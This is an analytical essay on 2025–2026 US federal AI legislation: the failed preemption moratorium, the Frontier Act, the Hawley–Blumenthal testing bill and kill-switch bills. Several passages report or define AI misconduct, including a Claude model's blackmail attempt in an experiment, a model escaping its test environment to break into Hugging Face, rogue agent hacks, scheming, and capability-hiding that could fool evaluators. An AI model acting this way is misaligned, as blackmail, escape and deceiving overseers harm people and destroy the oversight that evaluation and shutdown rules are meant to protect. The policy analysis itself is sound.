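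Blackburn pulled out the next day. She said the language could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws before it passed protections of its own. She and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, then offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at about four in the morning on July 1, 2025.

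The Senate was far less united than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium because he had already lost without Blackburn, and there was little point in making colleagues defend an unpopular clause. A few months later, Roll Call reported that he was still interested in a moratorium. The opposition included children's advocates, musicians, Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties, who mostly wanted to protect laws about everyday harms, so the vote was not about catastrophic risk. Greene had asked for the moratorium to be removed, and after it was, she voted for the final bill on July 3.

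### Preemption after the vote

In November 2025, Republican leaders again sought support for language to block states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. That month Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recalls in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The leaders could not find the votes and left the language out of the defense bill in early December.

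Greene announced her resignation during this fight, on November 21. Trump had withdrawn his support for her a week earlier, mainly because she wanted the government to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but her resignation statement listed moratoriums on state AI laws among the few issues on which she had broken with him. She left the House on January 5, 2026, so she could not vote on the later proposals.

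On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, much as Cruz had proposed. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right, which is why the order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions.

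Some House Republicans were uneasy about the order. Byron Donalds of Florida told NOTUS that he opposed a blanket federal moratorium and thought states were "uniquely positioned" to deal with privacy and safety. Clay Higgins of Louisiana called the states a "petri dish" for AI, and Mike Kennedy of Utah thought states could show Washington what good policy looks like. Mike Lawler of New York wanted a federal framework but was "not adamantly opposed to states having a say". Like Greene, all four saw a role for the states, but none mentioned superintelligence or mass death.

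Chapin Fay, a Republican strategist, also raised a political worry, warning the party's leaders in a memo that preemption could tie them to "a historically unpopular tech industry". NOTUS cites a poll by YouGov and the right-leaning Institute for Family Studies in which more than 40 percent of Trump voters opposed blocking state AI laws. A fellow at the institute said that multiple polls showed Trump voters opposed preemption "by a wide margin". The poll NOTUS cites could show a wide margin only if many Trump voters had no opinion, because forty-odd percent is not a majority.

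On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for the AI law it wanted from Congress. The framework asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability and not to create a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). By April, the outlet's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave the proposal little chance of passing.

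Blackburn had released her own draft on March 18, two days before the White House framework, and it also called for preemption. She wanted "one federal rulebook for AI", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The draft was consistent with her 2025 position that Congress should protect people before it blocked the states. It would have given developers a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, included safeguards for minors, and ended Section 230, the law that generally shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

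The administration also pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

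Colorado is the closest the campaign has come to a success. In May its governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI law, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have helped bring about the change, but the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it. Most states were less cautious and by June were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

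### The Frontier Act

The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws with nothing in exchange. Jay Obernolte, who had supported it, spent the following year on a version that included something in exchange. He worked with Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wanted more oversight of AI.

Their June 2026 draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words quoted by Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. On July 23 they introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined them. The bill overrides far fewer state laws than the draft did, but it has no three-year limit.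 (Roll Call was still giving the figure of three years in September.)

It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do at least one of these things:

- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that isn't publicly available
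- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition covers both misuse and loss of control, so it is broader than Mitt Romney's 2024 bill. The words "single incident" leave out slow disasters, such as an economy coming to depend on systems nobody can correct. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, which presumably includes much of what the military does with AI.

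The duties depend on a developer's size. Each level adds to the one before, and the money is counted over three years:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time it comes out; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from models used internally |
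| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A safety framework is a company's public account of how it handles catastrophic risk. It must explain what the company treats as a dangerous ability, how it tests for one, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. Many of the companies already publish something like this. The bill would make them follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

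The revenue test leaves a gap. A laboratory could raise $20 billion, sell nothing and work on superintelligence in private. Without revenue, it would not be a "large" developer, so it would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. If it never released a model, it would not have to publish a report either, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

Those incidents include theft of a model's weights and "loss of control" of a model, a phrase the bill does not define. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has increased. Claude's attempt to blackmail an executive would not qualify, because it happened in an experiment Anthropic had set up to see what the model would do. A real escape from a testing environment probably would qualify. Houchin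 mentioned one from that week when she explained her support in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, and called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

### The Commerce Department's powers

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, receive the incident reports and license the outside verifiers. The verifiers would get access to a company's staff, systems and unredacted records. They would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which is much harder than checking whether it follows its own rules.

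Precautions are "good enough" here if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each measured by both probability and size. A model with a 2 percent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, or 200 deaths on average, passes easily if it would probably speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives. Regulators do not usually treat aircraft this way, since they ground an unsafe plane however many people want to fly. The test is especially lenient for superintelligence, because the people building it expect its benefits to be almost unlimited.

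A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier could not stop a release, but the Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

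These orders could cover training and internal use, which Romney's bill could not have stopped. But the office Romney proposed could have blocked a release after an ordinary review, while an order under the Frontier Act would require a present or impending danger. The Act would also take away some federal power by making an emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

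### What states would lose

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits, and incident reports, but only where these concern catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and could sue companies that break the transparency and verification rules, although a suit by the U.S. attorney general would put theirs on hold.

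The word "new" could mean that laws already in force survive. The sponsors evidently do not read it that way, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Courts would have to decide unless the sponsors rewrote the sentence to make it clear.

A more serious problem is that the federal duties apply only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, while the ban on state rules protects developers of any AI model. If a smaller model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the bill would not require its developer to disclose the risk, and states could not require it either. The threshold may well have to come down, because dangerous abilities should need less computation as training gets more efficient, but the Under Secretary could only raise it.

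The timing favors the companies too. The ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the frameworks would not be due for a year. The duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed one with room for clients, so an official who disliked the policy could delay that duty by licensing nobody. This is a realistic worry because the president calls the dangers of AI a "hoax", as Roll Call reported in September.

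Greene's argument about uncertainty applies here because the bill leaves states most of their power over everyday harms but takes away much of their power over catastrophic ones, which are the hardest to foresee. A state could probably still require a kill switch, or make a developer pay for the damage its model causes, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

### The objections and the sponsors' replies

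The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In the Senate, Cantwell has said she would oppose preemption if the federal standard were too weak. Some AI safety advocates disliked the bill for the same reason.

Conservatives also had objections. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that states should take the lead. Another critic there complained that the draft replaced a state floor, a minimum that states may exceed, with a federal ceiling that they may not. The Institute for Law & AI thought the draft should not pass as written, but a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

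The July bill partly addressed that criticism on preemption by replacing the ban on state laws about AI development with preemption in the three narrower areas. Peters said that advice from researchers and civil society had improved the bill. But it also dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. That now looks like a mistake, because in September much of the public's information about the dangers came from people inside the companies.

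The sponsors mainly reply that one set of rules is better than many. Trahan said the bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard", and Franklin said it would spare startups by covering only a handful of companies. Franklin's point is a good defense of the federal duties but a weak one of preemption, because a state law can exempt small companies just as easily.

I think Subramanyam gave the better reply. He called the situation "a four-alarm fire", admitted that the bill was "not perfect", and said the country needed something that could pass. A national law with penalties and emergency powers would reach developers in states that have no AI safety law. Trahan similarly said at an event in September that the bill should "just be the start". She also wanted the Commerce Department to be in charge of AI safety, in public view, rather than the national security agencies.

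The midterms have since changed her position. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan called on November 19 for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. This would answer the complaint about a federal ceiling, but somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. If a state required companies to publish safety test results that federal law let them redact, the public would learn more about the danger, but a terrorist might also learn from the results.

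A floor would also give Republicans much less reason to support the bill. They want uniform rules, but under a floor a company would have to follow the federal law plus any stricter state laws. Trump could also veto the bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

Senate negotiators had been discussing a different bargain in September. Their draft would override state laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The companies would find this bill harder to like than the Frontier Act, but it is a more attractive trade for anyone who cares more about catastrophe than federalism. A federal power to stop a dangerous model would protect people in Georgia better than a California law that makes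 its developer write a report.

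## Testing before release: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Under the Frontier Act, developers and the outside verifiers they hire would do most of the checking. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the federal government to test frontier models itself. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced on September 29, 2025 as S. 2938, would give that job to the Department of Energy. The bill would not override any state laws.

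Choosing the Department of Energy makes some sense. It runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it already employs scientists with security clearances and owns some of the world's fastest computers.

In 2023 the same two senators published a framework that would have required companies to get a license to develop the most sophisticated models. The 2025 bill does not require a license, but Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* quotes a description in which its sponsors still contrasted it with proposals for a "hands-off approach to AI".

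### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The bill applies to any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that Biden's order and Romney's bill also used. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a resolution that became law, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as passing a new bill.

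The duties apply to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce. They also apply to a company that has taken steps to start a training run, so the bill can cover a developer long before it has anything to release. It may also cover a five-person firm that downloads another company's very large model and retrains it to draft contracts, because the bill does not define "substantially modifies".

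### What developers must hand over

Every covered developer would have to take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program and give the Secretary, on request, whatever the program needs. That could include the model's code, training data, and weights, as well as details of how the company designed and trained it.

The weights, data and code are close to the whole business of a company like OpenAI. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and someone who also had the data and code could start on its successor. The bill has no rules on how the department must protect what it receives. The department's long experience guarding nuclear secrets is some comfort, but several companies' weights in one place would be a very attractive target for foreign spies.

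### What the department would test for

The program would have to be running within 90 days of the bill becoming law, although the bill provides no money for it. Its tests would be classified. Red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies, and would try *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Independent outsiders would also assess the models where feasible. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks found and recommend ways to contain them.

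The tests are meant to measure how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition includes:

- "a loss-of-control scenario"
- "a risk of weaponization" by a hostile country, a terrorist group abroad or any other enemy of the United States
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
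- "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives the people who design or operate it
- an attempt at any of these

The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than usual. The definition covers a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", but also one that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". The second description includes a chatbot that writes 150 words when a user asks for 100, though the department would presumably ignore such a case.

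Claude's attempt to blackmail an executive in an experiment is a much better example of what the sponsors had in mind. The department's job would include running experiments like that one.

The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them. It can pursue broad objectives by itself for long stretches. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". And it may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

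The second characteristic sets a lower bar than the word superintelligence suggests, since many researchers use the term AGI for a system that only matches people at most tasks. The third makes danger part of the definition, so a system that outthought every living scientist but could not modify itself would not count. The bill requires the department to study whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and what the government could do if that seemed likely. Because it does not ban superintelligence, the details of the definition matter little.

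### What the ban on release would stop

The bill would bar developers from releasing a covered model unless they were taking part in the program and had answered the Secretary's requests. Release means selling the model or giving anyone outside the company access to it, including by publishing the weights. A developer that broke the ban or refused to take part in the program would pay at least $1 million a day.

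But the bill does not require a model to pass any test. If the department found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would write this in its report and recommend precautions. A developer that had cooperated fully could then release the model immediately without taking any of those precautions.

The bill does not even clearly require the tests to be finished before release. The program must "offer" testing and the developer must "participate", but the bill does not explain what counts as participating. The other two federal bills with testing rules give the government more power to act on a bad result:

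| | Romney's bill (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Frontier Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the model | The developer, using an evaluation that the Commerce Department designs | The Energy Department | The developer, with outside verifiers for the largest companies |
| Can the government stop a release because of the results? | Yes, after a review of up to 90 days | No | Only through an emergency order |
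| Fines | Up to $1 million a day for lesser violations | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for each violation, and up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Prison | Up to ten years | None | Up to ten years for willfully breaking an emergency order |

### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI. The department would have had as little as nine months of testing by then. The plan would have to include recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, an idea carried over from the senators' 2023 framework. The Secretary would also have to outline how the government could continuously monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest whether a new agency or more money is needed.

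The plan would have to evaluate whether the tested systems could escape human oversight, approach superintelligence or "pose existential risks to humanity", and offer options for addressing any such danger that looks imminent. The Secretary would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Under a separate clause, if superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the department must develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalization would mean the government taking over the AI companies, or at least their most powerful systems. Congress would not have to follow any of this advice.

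### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showed that the bill could miss some frontier models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was mainly about how AI companies might agree to slow down, but it also revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier when they came out. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the training figure.

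Kaplan did not say which models these were. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, were below the threshold. Nesov thought that the more powerful Mythos and Fable models could be above it and that Opus 5.5 probably was. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about three times the threshold.

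If Nesov is right, the threshold would have been of some use, because the bill would have covered Mythos, the model that alarmed Congress in April 2026. But it would not have covered most of the Claude models that people used that year. Anthropic would still have been in the program because of its largest models, with no obligations to the department for its smaller ones. A company that trained only efficient models would have had no obligations at all.

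The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that will probably miss more models as training becomes more efficient. Nesov suggested that Claude Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods might make training about three times as efficient. A company using those methods could then build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations, which the bill would not cover.

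The sponsors had some warning of this. Seven months before they introduced the bill, Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). The company also expected future models to be much bigger, which made the threshold look safer than it was. The research group Epoch AI had warned of the opposite problem, that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models above any fixed threshold or else keep raising it.

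The bill requires the department's plan to account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". But only Congress could act on that part of the plan, and doing so might take years. The department also might not know which models it was missing, because the bill does not require companies to report how much computation they use. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of that figure for Claude had typically been too high.

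Congress could lower the threshold. The European Union's AI law uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes. A lower threshold would cover many more models, but also more small companies. Congress could also measure what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that it doesn't capture.

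A mixed rule would probably work better. It could cover every model above 10²⁶ operations and any smaller one that did well on a short list of dangerous tasks, such as finding serious flaws in software. Developers would have to run the short test themselves, since otherwise the department would need to test every smaller model to find out which ones the rule covered.

### A year of fines

A developer that ignored the law for a year would owe at least $365 million in fines. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, so a year of minimum fines would cost the company about two days of revenue. A company that badly wanted to avoid giving the government its weights might decide to pay.

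The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. It does not explain how to choose a higher amount, so a company could always argue for the minimum.

The minimum fine is too high for small companies. A startup with $5 million in yearly revenue would owe more than that whole amount after six days, and nobody could reduce the fine even if the violation was minor. A fine based on revenue would suit both small and large companies better. For example, a fine of 3 percent of yearly revenue would be $150,000 for the startup and about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace.

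### The case for the bill

Without a law like this one, the government can test a frontier model only if its developer agrees. In May 2026, Jim Banks asked what would happen if a company refused. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make testing mandatory and set consequences for refusing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published an early analysis of the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) says the bill "looks great", mainly because officials would learn what the most advanced systems can do before the public gets them. The paper also describes the bill as a useful precedent. Once Congress had made AI companies accept even a small burden for safety, it could more easily ask for a larger one, and other countries would have more reason to take America seriously in talks about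 limiting AI.

The bill also appeals to people who are less sure about superintelligence. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* that federal oversight is needed if Silicon Valley is right about what it is building. If the companies are exaggerating, classified tests are a fairly cheap way to find out. This argument is good because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

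MIRI had two main complaints about the bill. First, superintelligence built in another country would be just as dangerous, so the department's plan should cover how to prevent or manage it abroad, most likely through international agreements. Second, the bill does not require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally.

The complaint about training and internal use is only partly right. A developer's duty to answer the Secretary's requests does not depend on release, so the Secretary could ask about a model still in training. But the Secretary would have to know the model existed, and the bill does not require companies to announce training runs. A company might also argue that a model it uses only internally is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

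The Hawley–Blumenthal ban applies only when a model leaves its developer's custody, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's rogue AI hack in 2026. California's frontier safety law did not cover the hack either, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called that a mistake.

On September 16, 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the right-leaning Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026). The coalition called for mandatory, independent evaluations before companies deploy models "both internally and externally", binding safety standards set by the government, and no weakening of state laws. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would leave state laws alone and require developers to take part in an evaluation program, but it would not set a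 binding standard for how safe a model has to be.

### The objections

#### Gatekeeping and delay

The libertarian magazine Reason attacked the bill the week it was introduced. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* said it would require companies to submit their models for "testing and approval before deployment". The article quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

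The bill does not mention approval, and a developer that cooperates may release a model that does badly on every test. But Ball has a point about how the program might work in practice. The Secretary could keep asking for more documents, or decide that a developer is not "participating" until the red team has finished. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and no appeals procedure. An administration with a grudge against a company could delay its product for months without formally rejecting it.

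Even an honest department might be slow. Jack Clark estimated that Anthropic's own researchers would need about a month just to check one model for a sleeper agent. The department would know less about the model, deal with more companies and have more dangers to look for. Reason argued that all this would take time and resources away from keeping America ahead in AI.

A deadline would fix much of this. If the department had not finished testing within, say, 60 days, the developer could release the model while it continued. A rushed department would miss some dangers, but the current text does not let it block a dangerous model anyway. The sponsors would lose very little by accepting a deadline and would have a much better answer to Ball.

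#### Smaller firms

Reason warned that the bill would make developers spend time and money. The bill's supporters can reply that a company able to train a model with 10²⁶ operations is rarely small, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars and was still below that threshold.

That answers the objection for companies that train their own models, but not for a five-person firm that retrains someone else's. Such a firm might have to hand over training data it never had, and could face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. The sponsors could exempt firms that modify a model the department has already tested, unless the changes add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards.

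#### Vague triggers

The bill's definition of an adverse incident is vague. A "significant erosion" of healthy labor markets could mean a million lost jobs or a one-year drop in work for translators. The phrase is also oddly narrow if read literally, because the word "and" suggests that civil liberties and economic competition must suffer at the same time. Reason magazine considered the fear of imminent job losses overblown.

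The vague definition of "adverse incident" is a less serious defect because the bill does not punish companies for causing one. The definition determines which events the department collects data on, and companies are fined for refusing to cooperate or for releasing a model without complying. Hawley addressed liability for the harm itself in another bill the same week.

A different weakness of the labor-market clause is that the department could not test very well for effects on jobs. A red team can find out in a laboratory whether a model tries to copy itself or helps with a weapon, but not whether accountants will still have jobs in three years. The department would have to rely on economic forecasts, and work on those could take staff away from the dangers it can measure.

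#### Nationalization

Reason called the clause on nationalization ominous, while MIRI took it as a sign that the sponsors were serious about superintelligence. Nationalization is only an option for the department to study, but many Republicans would find it hard to vote for a bill that mentions it.

Nationalization would do more to limit the power of AI companies than to prevent loss of control. A superintelligence that nobody could control would be no safer under government ownership. Public ownership might still help by ending the race between American companies, since a single owner would be free to wait. But Congress could order a study of nationalization at any time, so the clause adds little to the bill and probably loses it votes.

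#### Models that hide what they can do

More basically, the tests might not work. Under the bill, the department must look for systems that hide their "true capabilities and objectives". A system that hid them well would get a clean report, and officials would then trust it more than they should. Access to the weights and training data gives the department a better chance of catching this than ordinary users have, but a clean report would still be weak evidence that a very capable model was safe.

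### The demand for a vote in September 2026

A year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. Solender reported the letter on September 15, 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The senators wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked into public websites and systems, removing any remaining doubt about the damage they could do. They added that "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer" and that industry-led evaluations "are not enough."

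The passages Solender quoted are about AI acting out of control. This was a change of emphasis from the bill's launch, when both senators had talked about labor markets and civil liberties as well as security, though they usually describe the danger of AI in quite different terms. Unreleased models had caused at least some of that summer's incidents, so the senators' best evidence supported a stronger bill than the one they had written.

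Hawley made a much gentler case to reporters that day. "I think the administration is doing some of this informally," he told Roll Call, adding that he was glad. He wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue.

The remark was probably meant to reassure Republicans that the bill would only put into law what Trump's officials were already doing. The best argument for a law is that informal testing depends on the goodwill of the companies and of whoever is in office. The bill would do less about unpublished test results, the subject of Ted Budd's June letter, because its own tests are classified. Congress would get the department's plan, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the results, although Blumenthal had promised at the launch that the program would inform the public.

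### The bill's prospects

The leaders did not take up the demand before the election. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that no AI proposal was close to a vote. John Thune was working on a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Ted Cruz, whose committee had received the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in 2025, was also working on the Thune–Klobuchar bill. By the end of September, Hawley had turned to liability and held a hearing on it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the hearing as putting him at odds with much of his party.

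In early December 2026 the bill still appeared to be in the Commerce Committee. Its cosponsors were Blumenthal and probably Marsha Blackburn, and the September warnings do not seem to have attracted any more. If the bill does not pass in the lame-duck session, the senators will have to reintroduce it in January.

Mandatory testing has a better chance in the next Senate, though perhaps not in Hawley's version. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called in September for strong federal standards with "independent testing". She has also released a framework on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In a November 19 letter to the candidates for majority leader, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote that the Senate was acting "too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for a plan on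 the first day to support third-party evaluations, and suggested considering a ban on AI that improves itself without human control.

If Democrats write the next testing bill, they will still need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. Hawley's should be one of the easiest to get. Republicans who share Ball's worry about a veto point would be harder to win over, especially if the new bill let the government block a release, a power Hawley and Blumenthal left out of their bill.

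## Emergency shutdown: the Kennedy and Lieu–Moran bills

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is about checking a model before the public can use it. John Kennedy of Louisiana and Nathaniel Moran of Texas each sponsored a bill to deal with a model already in use that starts doing something dangerous. Both bills would require a kill switch, a means of shutting down an AI system in an emergency. Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the company in control of the switch. Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

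### What the House bill requires

Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House on July 23, 2026, the same day as the Frontier Act. Their bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the current market price of cloud computing. That price tends to fall, so a system just above the threshold could drop below it a year or two later without becoming any safer.

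A company has duties only if it runs one of these systems, or a product built on one, and offers it to outsiders. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic easily qualify. A laboratory that had never sold anything would not qualify, even if it was close to building superintelligence. The Frontier Act has much the same gap.

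The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to write rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The rules would require each company to be able to stop running a system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. The agency would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down or going back to an earlier version.

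The Secretary could give a company orders only after a "covered incident", which has to happen outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
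- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Most of these require no damage. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights. A coding agent that quietly removed a limit on which files it could edit would probably qualify, even if its edits were correct.

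The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. For the coding agent, that action should be much milder than a full shutdown. The company would have to keep the model's weights and activity records, warn its users, and confirm that it had complied. The agency would then check.

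A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not pause the order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, whereas a final order under the Frontier Act would lapse after 90 days unless the government renewed it.

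Congress could not simply pass both bills as they stand. The Frontier Act makes its own emergency orders the only kind allowed for imminent catastrophic risks, so a company could argue that the act rules out many of the orders Lieu and Moran want.

Fines would run up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Even the higher fine may be too low to deter disobedience, because Anthropic, with revenue of about $185 million a day, would lose far more by taking all its models offline than by paying it. The Attorney General could also sue, and a company would find it much harder to defy a judge's order than to pay a fine.

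### The incidents the sponsors cited

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, said the bill addresses the problems behind two recent events. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the models were so good at hacking.

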